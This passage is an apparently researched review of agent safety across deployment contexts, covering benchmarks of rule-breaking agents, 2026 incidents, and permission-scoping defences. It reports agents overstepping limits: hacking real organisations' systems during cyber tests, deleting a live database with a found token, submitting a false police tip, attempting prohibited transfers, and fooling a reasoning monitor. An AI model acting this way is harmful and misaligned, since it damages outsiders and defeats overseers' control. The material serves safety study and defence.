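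Much of this seems to come from the format of the questions. Most were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split them up, so the separate calls answered open questions. Gringras therefore tested format separately. Asking the same question openly instead of as multiple choice raised the score for bias by 4.8 points and for sycophancy by 19.6. With the format held fixed, a scaffold that passed on the whole question made almost no difference. Of 1,100 multiple-choice answers, 772 were safe both with and without the scaffold, and for open questions 837 were safe with it and 843 without.

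Losing the answer options can't be the whole cause, because open questions scored higher on bias and sycophancy, whereas map-reduce lowered the overall score. The score may drop when the software turns open answers back into a choice among options that the separate calls were never given. Gringras also scored the two formats by different methods, so part of the gap comes from the measurement. A programming error had earlier produced a false gap of 48 points on a control test, which Gringras found by reading the raw answers. A difference between two contexts may therefore come from the scoring rather than the agent.

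The small pooled effects also hide large effects on individual models that cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an operator who relied on the average would misjudge its effect on both models.

Gringras tested the model's answers, not its actions. The tool-using scaffold offered only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and the model used one of them in about a quarter of the runs. Scores stayed within two points, which is reassuring about how the model answers questions but is little evidence about whether it would issue a refund it shouldn't.

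### What models say, attempt and bring about

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that answering a question about a situation is very different from acting in it. A safety questionnaire might use a short paragraph to describe an email about a model's replacement and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. The model answers in a word or two. An agent would find the email among chat messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, would have to work out that it mattered, and could act on it through many tools. They see no reason to expect the same behaviour in both cases, but concede that the question is empirically open.

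After running the benchmark, Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs. GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 cases of misconduct as unethical, and Grok 4.20 did so for 46 of 49. As judges, these models usually recognised the misconduct they had committed as agents.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a more direct experiment. Two models received requests to transfer money from a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger one into parts. In a third of the 1,500 runs, the model could only reply in text. In the other runs it had a working transfer tool, and the bank blocked prohibited transfers in half of them and let them through in the other half.

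Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rules. Mistral 7B did so in up to 18% of runs, depending on the type of request, although both models are described as perfectly compliant in the paper's summary. With tools, the share of runs in which the model attempted or made a prohibited transfer was as follows.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
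| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

The text-only runs are only partly comparable with the others, because they measure what a model says rather than what it does. A model without a transfer tool can't make a prohibited transfer, so it gives up nothing by refusing in words. The results also come from one task and two models that are old by 2026 standards. Still, a tester who read only Llama's text replies would have expected no violations and been badly wrong about the agent.

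Yu and colleagues also report that, for requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. They conclude that the bank's enforcement stopped nearly half of the violations, but the figures don't clearly support this. In their design, completed violations come from the runs in which the bank blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain why there were fewer. The 41% is also exactly half of 82%, and the bank blocked nothing in half of the 100 runs. If Yu and colleagues divided the completed violations by all 100 runs, Llama behaved the same way whether or not the bank enforced its rules.

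Counting attempts separately is still a good idea. If the shop's chat has never issued a wrong refund, either the model never requests one or the harness blocks several a day. In the second case, moving the model to the nightly job, where the check is missing, would let those refunds through. The shop can tell which is true only if the enforcement point records the requests it refuses.

### Rules from earlier in a long run

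An agent's situation can change over a long run even if its configuration stays the same. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that a user states once and never withdraws. In its example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email. Many harmless exchanges later, the user asks it to carry on tidying but doesn't repeat the rule.

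They wrote 103 such scenarios, involving email, files, finance and other work, and ran each in four versions, five times per model. The history between the original request and its resumption was either short or long, and the user either restated the rule or didn't. For GPT-5.5, the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule was:

| | Rule restated | Rule only in earlier conversation |
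|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The failures appeared only when the history was long and the rule was left unstated. A tester who tried a long run with the rule restated, and then a short run without it, would have measured 1.0% both times and missed the problem. Contexts differ in many settings at once, so checking settings one at a time can't establish that an agent is safe in all their combinations.

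The other four models that Shen and colleagues accessed through their developers' services broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs in the worst condition, and the small Qwen3.5-4B did so in 31.1%. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is short for an agent that works overnight. The experiment doesn't show whether the rate keeps rising with longer histories.

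Repetition matters too. Suppose that at every opportunity to break a rule the agent has at least a probability ε of doing so, whatever has happened before. Over *n* opportunities, the probability of at least one violation is then at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand and 3,000 refunds a night, the chance of at least one violation a night is about 95%. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that a violation becomes certain in the long run if the lower bounds on the risk at each opportunity add up to infinity. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved at each opportunity, the total could never exceed 2%. Their experiment measures failures over single tasks, so it can't show that a real agent's risk stays above some minimum.

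They also tried combining software that finds and restates the old rule with an audit of each action before it takes effect. Together these reduced GPT-5.5's violation rate from 12.4% to zero and raised the share of tasks it completed safely from 76.3% to 94.0%. On Qwen3.5-4B, restating the rule reduced violations from 31.1% to 4.3%, and the audit alone reduced them to 2.1%. The audit depends on a language model to extract the rule from the conversation, so it cannot enforce a rule that the model misses.

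Jia and colleagues tested length differently, by letting 180 of their scenarios run for up to ten turns instead of four. Unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. They had included extra scenarios of two kinds that they expected to be sensitive to length. In scenarios where small errors accumulate, unsafe runs rose from 22 to 28 out of 35. In those where the agent drifts from its original goal, the count stayed at 22. In the remaining scenarios, the unsafe rate rose by 4.5 percentage points.

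*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* reports the opposite effect, that agents were safer after completing a few ordinary tasks. It recommends giving an agent such tasks before it could face dangerous requests. Both findings can hold, because a model may get better at recognising harmful requests as a run goes on but worse at applying a particular user's rule. Together they make it hard to pick one run length as the worst case and test only that.

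### Newer models and artificial tests

Inconsistency could be a fault of weaker models that will disappear as models improve. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no misconduct in any of Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios under either wording, and Jia and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was much safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But 40 scenarios is a small sample, so the Claude result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.8% across scenarios of this kind.

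The trend is not uniform, though. Li and colleagues compared nine families of models with their predecessors on the same scenarios. Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes in the rate clearly exceeded sampling noise, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Severity clearly fell in three other families. Developers have since released newer models than any in these experiments, which may be steadier, but an operator can't assume that from the version number.

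The other complaint, that the scenarios are artificial, is correct. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail in use. Yu and colleagues expect lower violation rates in everyday work, where ambiguity, pressure and the power to act rarely occur together. The 66.7% and 85% figures are therefore not forecasts of how often agents will fail in use. The case for checking every context requires only that agents' behaviour can change with context, which artificial tests can show if they hold other conditions fixed.

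Some of the reassuring results are also weaker because the tests were artificial. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a model may recognise that it is being tested, so the test is itself a distinct context. If the shop's model behaves well with a simulated payment service, predicting its behaviour with the live one is still as uncertain as predicting its behaviour in the nightly job from its behaviour in the chat. None of these experiments followed one agent through two real deployments, so how often an agent's behaviour changes in practice remains unknown.

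## Incidents in which the permissions in force were not the ones intended

The argument for checking every context also depends on the permissions in force often differing from the ones people intended. The best evidence comes from incidents that companies and a British government institute disclosed between April and October 2026. In the four cases below, the owners either didn't know what their agent was allowed to do or hadn't thought through what it might do with that permission.

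| Case | Agent's role | Permissions the owners had in mind | Permissions in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests, disclosed July 2026 | Solving hacking exercises before a model's release | The exercise network, with no internet access | The exercise network and the open internet |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Solving hacking exercises | Internet access for downloading tools | Open internet access for any purpose |
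| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a trial copy of the company's system | A stored token good only for changing web domains | The same token, good for deleting live data |
| Anthropic's web tasks, July 2026 | Making up and performing example tasks on random web pages | No logins, purchases, personal data or destructive submissions | Submitting forms on live public sites |

### A test environment with an open connection

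Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems, typically by having it find secret information on a made-up company's network. Outside firms build some of these exercises. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

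All six runs used exercises from one partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left internet access open. Neither firm knew until the review. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

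The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure the risk of running a model with the connection open, because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained access and doesn't state how many had a working connection. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

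Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the systems the model was supposed to touch. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to the real internet. Still, the rates are some evidence that the incidents were rare mainly because few runs combined an open connection with an exercise the model couldn't solve as intended.

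### Relying on one layer

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its released models, including classifiers (separate models that detect and block misuse), to measure what the underlying model could do. The models kept their safety training. Anthropic considers such tests safe only in a contained environment, so removing the safeguards depended on containment that nobody had confirmed. When it later ran its safeguards on the three incidents from the July report, it found that the classifiers on the released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

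Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. Under its new rules, cyber evaluations run without internet access by default, and testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation. The rules apply to Anthropic and to the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

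The missing check was a block on outgoing connections from the test machines. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic set its own computing clusters to refuse all outgoing traffic by default, but it concedes that "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." A context-invariant check would have stopped all four incidents. Anthropic also believes that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Verification is the part of the definition that matters most here, because everyone involved assumed that the block was present.

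A network block also works regardless of how the model interprets its surroundings. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to its prompt, which gave the models a false description of their permissions and so led them to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thought that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented this. Its guidance now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.

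Anthropic's later experiments support this remedy only in part. Anthropic restarted the recorded runs from chosen points, changed the evidence the model saw and watched what it did next. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the company was in scope. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when the signs of a real environment became clearer, and it stopped only when they were unambiguous. The third, an internal research model, had stopped by itself in the original run after concluding that its target was real. It carried on in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

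Some monitoring had the same weakness as the prompt. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated references to a simulation. A check that relies on the agent's description of its own situation is no more reliable than one that relies on a machine's "test" label.

### Tests whose network settings were correct

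In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a test in which checking the network settings would have revealed nothing wrong. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. Seven models made 122 attempts at hacking exercises. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

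AISI had chosen to give the agents internet access, but it had no check on how they used it. It had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but in its cyber tests it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the intended scope, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed and acted the same way. Checking the prompts might have caught that error. The test would have passed a comparison of actual with intended permissions. It does not meet the definition of a context-invariant check, however, because in this context the agents could act against outsiders unchecked.

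Whether a check would have stopped the agents depends on its details. Much of the harmful activity took place on GitHub, a site where developers share software. A list of approved addresses might well have included GitHub, because agents often download tools from it. The check would have had to allow those downloads while blocking anything the agents tried to publish. AISI is now building such controls into its cyber tests, and its staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

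Verified network settings would also not have prevented the incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. Its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

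### A token that could do more than its owner knew

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It hit a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

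The agent used a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at its hosting company, Railway, and did not know that it also allowed deleting live data. The only rules against destructive actions were in the agent's instructions. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running irreversible commands in the version-control software unless the user requested them. Read literally, that rule did not cover a deletion request sent to a hosting company.

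In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. He lists tokens that cover a single workspace, project or environment, and says PocketOS's token covered the whole account because Railway's process for creating tokens did not make clear which kind to pick. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens on his list are limited to part of an account but not to particular types of action, except for those that users grant to third-party apps. A project token for managing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete its database.

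They agree that the missing check was a delay before deletion. Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their accounts, had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request through Railway's programming interface, which programs and agents use, took effect at once. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through the interface now wait 48 hours too.

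Either of two checks, applied in every context, would have prevented most of the damage. A check that the token was meant for this operation or this environment would have blocked the request. If the 48-hour delay had covered both routes, Railway would still have accepted the request, but the data would have been recoverable. PocketOS would have had time to recover it, because the company noticed the loss almost immediately and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

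Railway eventually recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. In the meantime, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and the car rental firms that used it had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars. The deletion was not high-consequence by a strict test of reversibility, but it harmed firms that had no say in how PocketOS stored its tokens.

### Instructions that didn't mention forms

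On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases, in which its models had acted on live websites in ways it had not intended. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages when, on July 18, it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic explained that it had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions."

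The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

A more complete instruction might have prevented this tip, but two other cases in the same disclosure show why instructions alone are not enough. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in another evaluation Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission, but submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

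In all three cases, the model could submit to the live site without any further check. A check in the browsing tool could have blocked each submission without evaluating whether the tip was true or whether the model had understood the page. Banning all submissions would block much ordinary browsing, because the search box on a public page is also a form. For tests, a workable rule is to allow submissions only to sites that the testers own.

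Such a check would have helped less in two cases that involved permissions set by other organizations. A local government's property map and a state agency's public dashboard each gave working tokens to any visitor, and Mythos 5 used them to obtain data that the public normally pays for. One case occurred while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, not in an evaluation. The servers accepted the tokens as valid, so a check on Anthropic's side would have had to account for the fee. A check would have been more reliable on the agencies' own servers, which should not have allowed direct queries with a token meant for viewing a map.

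Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. The earlier cutoff had covered only cybersecurity evaluations and some others it considered high-risk, and an evaluation in which a model filled in sample web forms probably didn't look dangerous enough to include. Anthropic has also added measures that detect and block these actions. They stopped every reported case in testing, but they may do worse on cases nobody has seen yet, and they run in most evaluations rather than all of them.

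### How far to trust these accounts

Nearly all of this information comes from organisations with something at stake. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. The PocketOS agent's written explanation is likewise weak evidence of what that agent believed, although Crane presents it as a confession. Crane blames Railway and the maker of the coding tool, while Abdelwahab stresses the safeguards the agent bypassed.

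But these disputes are mostly about blame. Nobody disputes that Irregular's test machines were online or that the domain token could delete a live database. This is fairly strong evidence for the narrow point that permissions can be much wider than their owners believe, even at companies that take security seriously.

The evidence is much weaker on how often this happens. Anthropic's four security incidents came from one partner's exercises and had the same cause, so they are closer to one mistake than to four. Organisations also tend to find such mistakes only after something has gone wrong, and Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. None of these organisations has published a count of near misses, in which a check was missing but no harm followed. In August, Anthropic said it had found various misconfigurations in its internal test environments, which models had used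 without compromising any outside system, but it did not say how many.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported the same month that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring about harm, but a scan for attacks doesn't show how many environments had an open connection that no agent used.

Outsiders can check only part of what the companies report. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, that Anthropic itself judged the October cases to have had minimal real-world impact, and that it did not name the outside bodies involved because some had asked it not to. The Philadelphia police publicly described the case that involved them and called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. More independent evidence may come from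 METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees now have access to Anthropic's internal systems, and METR can publish its findings on incidents without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions.

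## Least privilege and the scoping of agent permissions

Least privilege is the principle of giving a program or person only the permissions needed for the current job. The PocketOS agent's job, for example, did not require a token that could delete live data. Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege among their 1975 design principles because it limits the damage that an accident or error can do, and they compared it to the military "need-to-know" rule.

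Few organisations achieve least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a software vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which users and programs exercised only 1% of the permissions they held, and a survey of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Surplus permissions tend to stay in place because nobody notices them when they go unused.

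### The confused deputy

Surplus permissions are dangerous even in a program that works as designed, because an outsider may be able to make the program use them. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own folder to record usage statistics. The company kept its billing records in the same folder. A user who had no right to change the billing file gave its name as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone steers into using its rights for the wrong party.

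Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call language-model agents "confused deputies by construction" because they act on natural-language instructions, which may come from anyone whose text reaches them. If the shop's chat assistant uses an account that can open every order, a customer who types in a neighbour's order number may see the neighbour's address, because the order system accepts the assistant's valid credential. The shop can give the assistant a narrower account. It can also have the order system check the customer's rights along with the assistant's, as the intersection formula requires, which protects the neighbour even if the account stays broad.

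An agent without permission to unlock a door can ask another agent that has permission. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any agent action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. By this definition, an agent can escalate its privileges even if every credential it uses is valid.

### Needs that nobody knows in advance

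Least privilege assumes that someone knows in advance what access a job needs. A payroll program does the same work every month, so its author can list the files it opens. People use agents because they can give an agent a different job each time, and the agent may not find out what a job requires until it is halfway through.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools there. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that may concern another repository. A token limited to the first task would not allow the others, so users tend to issue the broad one.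 In a case reported in 2025, an agent with such a token read its user's private repositories and published their contents, following instructions it found in a public repository.

If the tasks in a fixed role need the permission sets N₁, N₂, …, Nₖ, the role must have at least their union, N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ. During task *i*, everything in that union outside Nᵢ is surplus. Adding a new kind of task to the role never shrinks this surplus and usually enlarges it, so the most versatile agents tend to have the most permissions they don't need.

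Operators can't rely on a capable model to choose the least powerful tool that does the job. Parkinson and colleagues report that *When lower privileges suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 scenarios. Of 11 models, 6 chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less powerful one would have been enough. This doesn't show that harm would have followed, since a powerful tool can do a small job correctly.

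*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broad tools and an open-ended set of tasks, from domain-specific ones, such as an airline's booking assistant. The shop's refund agent is domain-specific, so its needs are more predictable and most of its limits can be written down before it starts.

### Five levels of scope

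An operator can limit an agent at five levels. For the customer who wants $60 back on a broken lamp, order number 48213, the shop could set these limits as follows.

| Level | What the operator decides | Setting for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Which tools the model can see at all | Order lookup and refund, but not bulk edits |
| Call | Whether a visible tool may run now | One refund, and only after the agent has looked up the order |
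| Arguments | What values the call may contain | This order, up to its price, back to the card that paid |
| Data returned | What the tool sends back to the model | Item, price and delivery date, without the card number or other customers' orders |
| Rights passed on | What a sub-agent receives | The photo of the lamp for the sub-agent that inspects it, and no refund tool |

Each level covers something the others miss. Hiding the bulk-edit tool closes the second path to a refund through edited orders, whereas a limit on the refund tool's arguments would leave it open. Restricting the returned data matters even if every call is legitimate, because the model can repeat anything it has read. The shop can combine the limits on the call and its arguments in one rule:

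```
allow issue_refund if
    order  = 48213
    amount ≤ $60
    payee  = the card that paid for order 48213
once, until this chat ends
refuse every other use of issue_refund
```

If the agent fills in the rule's order number and price, it sets its own limit. The order number should come from the customer's signed-in account, and the $60 from the shop's price records, minus anything already refunded.

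### Lists and short-lived credentials

The simplest way to scope an agent's permissions is to give each role a fixed list of tools. The list is easy to read and adds no run-time overhead, but it controls only which tools the agent can see. It can't let a refund role issue a $60 refund while blocking a $6,000 one.

An agent can also have a separate list of permitted tools for each task. Tiffany and colleagues had a model write such a list from the user's request, as a baseline for their own system. Even if an attacker had complete control of the agent, the lists would have ruled out 83% to 87% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo's short office and banking tasks, mostly because those attacks needed a tool that the task didn't. The lists would have ruled out only 32% of 212 attacks on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks across 32 software applications, where the researchers had written attacks that misused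 tools the task needed.

Time limits also reduce an agent's excess permissions. Instead of a permanent key, the agent gets a credential for one task, which then expires. GitHub can already issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving more powerful permissions shorter durations. They divide 60 minutes by a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, so an agent could hold read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative rights for less than seven minutes.

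They would also charge the agent for extra access from a budget, at a rate per minute of

1/(1 − φ) × (sum of the weights held)

Here φ is a multiplier that rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted input, private data and a way to change something outside. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. In their example, an agent fixing a public project's build has already read comments from strangers, so reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change the code adds a second element, which raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In their simulation, an agent that reads first, requests write access once it understands the fault and gives up both permissions afterwards uses 93 units and holds write access for six minutes. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units.

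Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters behind these figures to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has tested whether models respond to such prices. Expiry works however the model responds. But an agent can still do serious harm with a short-lived credential, since it can publish a customer list in seconds.

### Rules checked on every call

Checking each call and its arguments against a rule narrows permissions further. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with allow and deny rules that set conditions on the arguments. An operator can fix the rules for an agent or have a model derive them from the user's request. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the system can narrow the rules by itself but needs approval to widen them.

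Hong and colleagues measured how many of an agent's safety and security rules ordinary code can enforce. They collected rules from two benchmarks, one for an airline's customer service and one for a car's voice assistant, and had a model write a set for an assistant that handles medical records. After they removed statements that weren't rules about the agent's behaviour, code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 (74%). A simple check was enough for 88 of the 93, most often a comparison before the tool runs, such as confirming that the customer cancelling a ticket owns it. The share was higher for the two existing benchmarks (59 of 69) than for the model-written medical set (34 of 57).

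They then ran agents whose instructions contained all the rules, first without the checks and then with them. The middle column gives the share of tasks in which an agent without checks broke at least one enforceable rule.

| Benchmark and model | Rule broken without checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36%, then 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68%, then 70% |
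| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59%, then 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59%, then 67% |

With the checks on, agents necessarily broke no rules, because the code rejects any call that breaks one. The more informative result is that agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as they did without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason lets the agent correct itself instead of finishing with a wrong result. The airline gains are too small to distinguish from chance, so the safe conclusion is that the checks did not reduce the agents' usefulness. Without checks, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of tasks when users deliberately pushed it to, so instructions alone protected it poorly.

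The rules that code couldn't enforce were about tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation and common sense. One rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a programmer could block the compensation tool until the customer types exactly "compensation", but this would annoy nearly everyone. The shop has the same difficulty with a rule that limits refunds to items that arrived broken, because code can check that a customer uploaded a photo but can't verify with certainty what it shows.

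### Policies written for one task

A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of rules like an airline's, so Tiffany and colleagues generate rules for each request. Their system, Sapien, works in four steps:

1. A model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, and nothing from outside, and writes a policy.
2. The policy specifies which sequences of calls are allowed, and ties the arguments of later calls to the results of earlier ones.
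3. Ordinary software checks each call against the policy and the calls made so far.
4. If the software refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the agent must first look up the transactions. It can then send money only to a sender in those transactions, and only an amount that appears there. A list of allowed tools can't express this limit, because nobody knows the name or the amount until the agent has looked.

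When a user asks the agent to do whatever is on an online to-do list, the first policy allows only fetching the page, and the system then writes a second policy based on the page's contents. The second policy is unsafe if a stranger can edit the page. For properties that code can't judge, such as whether an email is a faithful summary, a policy can include a yes-or-no question for another model to answer. A wrong answer can't allow any other tool or recipient, because the rest of the policy still applies.

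Under the same assumption of a completely hijacked agent, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 65% on Toolathlon, twice as many as the lists of tools. Depending on the model, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy, and their success rate on Toolathlon stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Agents restricted by lists completed fewer Toolathlon tasks than agents using Sapien. A model drawing up a list must either allow email entirely or forbid it, and often forbids it, whereas a policy can allow email to one recipient.

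When Sapien lost a task, it was often because the policy-writing model had guessed wrong about data it hadn't seen. In one case, the policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, while the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Most attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of content, such as a false statement in a document that the agent was supposed to write. Writing the policies also takes time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

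These results provide little evidence about coding agents. On Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues denied every agent a tool for running arbitrary Python code and required Sapien's policies to restrict which shell commands the agent could use. They acknowledge that checking arguments cannot determine what an arbitrary program will do. Most agent tools that developers install are for software work, where command lines are common.

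### Tools that appear only when needed

Checking a call stops the agent from completing a forbidden action. Iyer and Suresh Babu go further and hide the tool from the model until it is needed and authorized. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, every tool has a description of what must be true before it runs, what it makes true, how risky it is, and which facts authorize its use. At each step, the software works out the most efficient route to the goal and shows the model only the next tool on it. If that tool is risky and its authorizing fact is missing, the software hides it and shows a tool that can establish the fact, such as one that confirms an email's recipient. If no such tool exists, the agent has to stop and ask for help.

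They first tested this with a worst-case agent, a simple program that follows any planted instruction whenever the tool it names is visible.

| What the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Any tool that could run now | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool on the route, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
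| The next tool on the route, with gating | 0.18 | 0% |

All five methods completed every ordinary task. Iyer and Suresh Babu repeated two of the conditions with seven commercial and open models, which gave the same results as the simple program, 25% without gating and 0% with it. The test design largely explains this agreement. The 25% comes from the 20 of 80 stress tasks that were designed to contain a risky shortcut, and with gating the models had little chance of calling a tool that the software had hidden.

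Setting the risk weight λ too low made the method less useful, but not less safe. The software picks the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the route's risk, where a high-risk step counts as 4 and a low-risk step as 0. A one-step shortcut with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, so the software picks a route of L low-risk steps instead only if λ is greater than (L − 1)/4. With λ at 0.5, the software kept choosing the shortcut and then hid its tool for lack of authorization, so half of the tasks that needed a risky action failed, compared with none at λ = 2.

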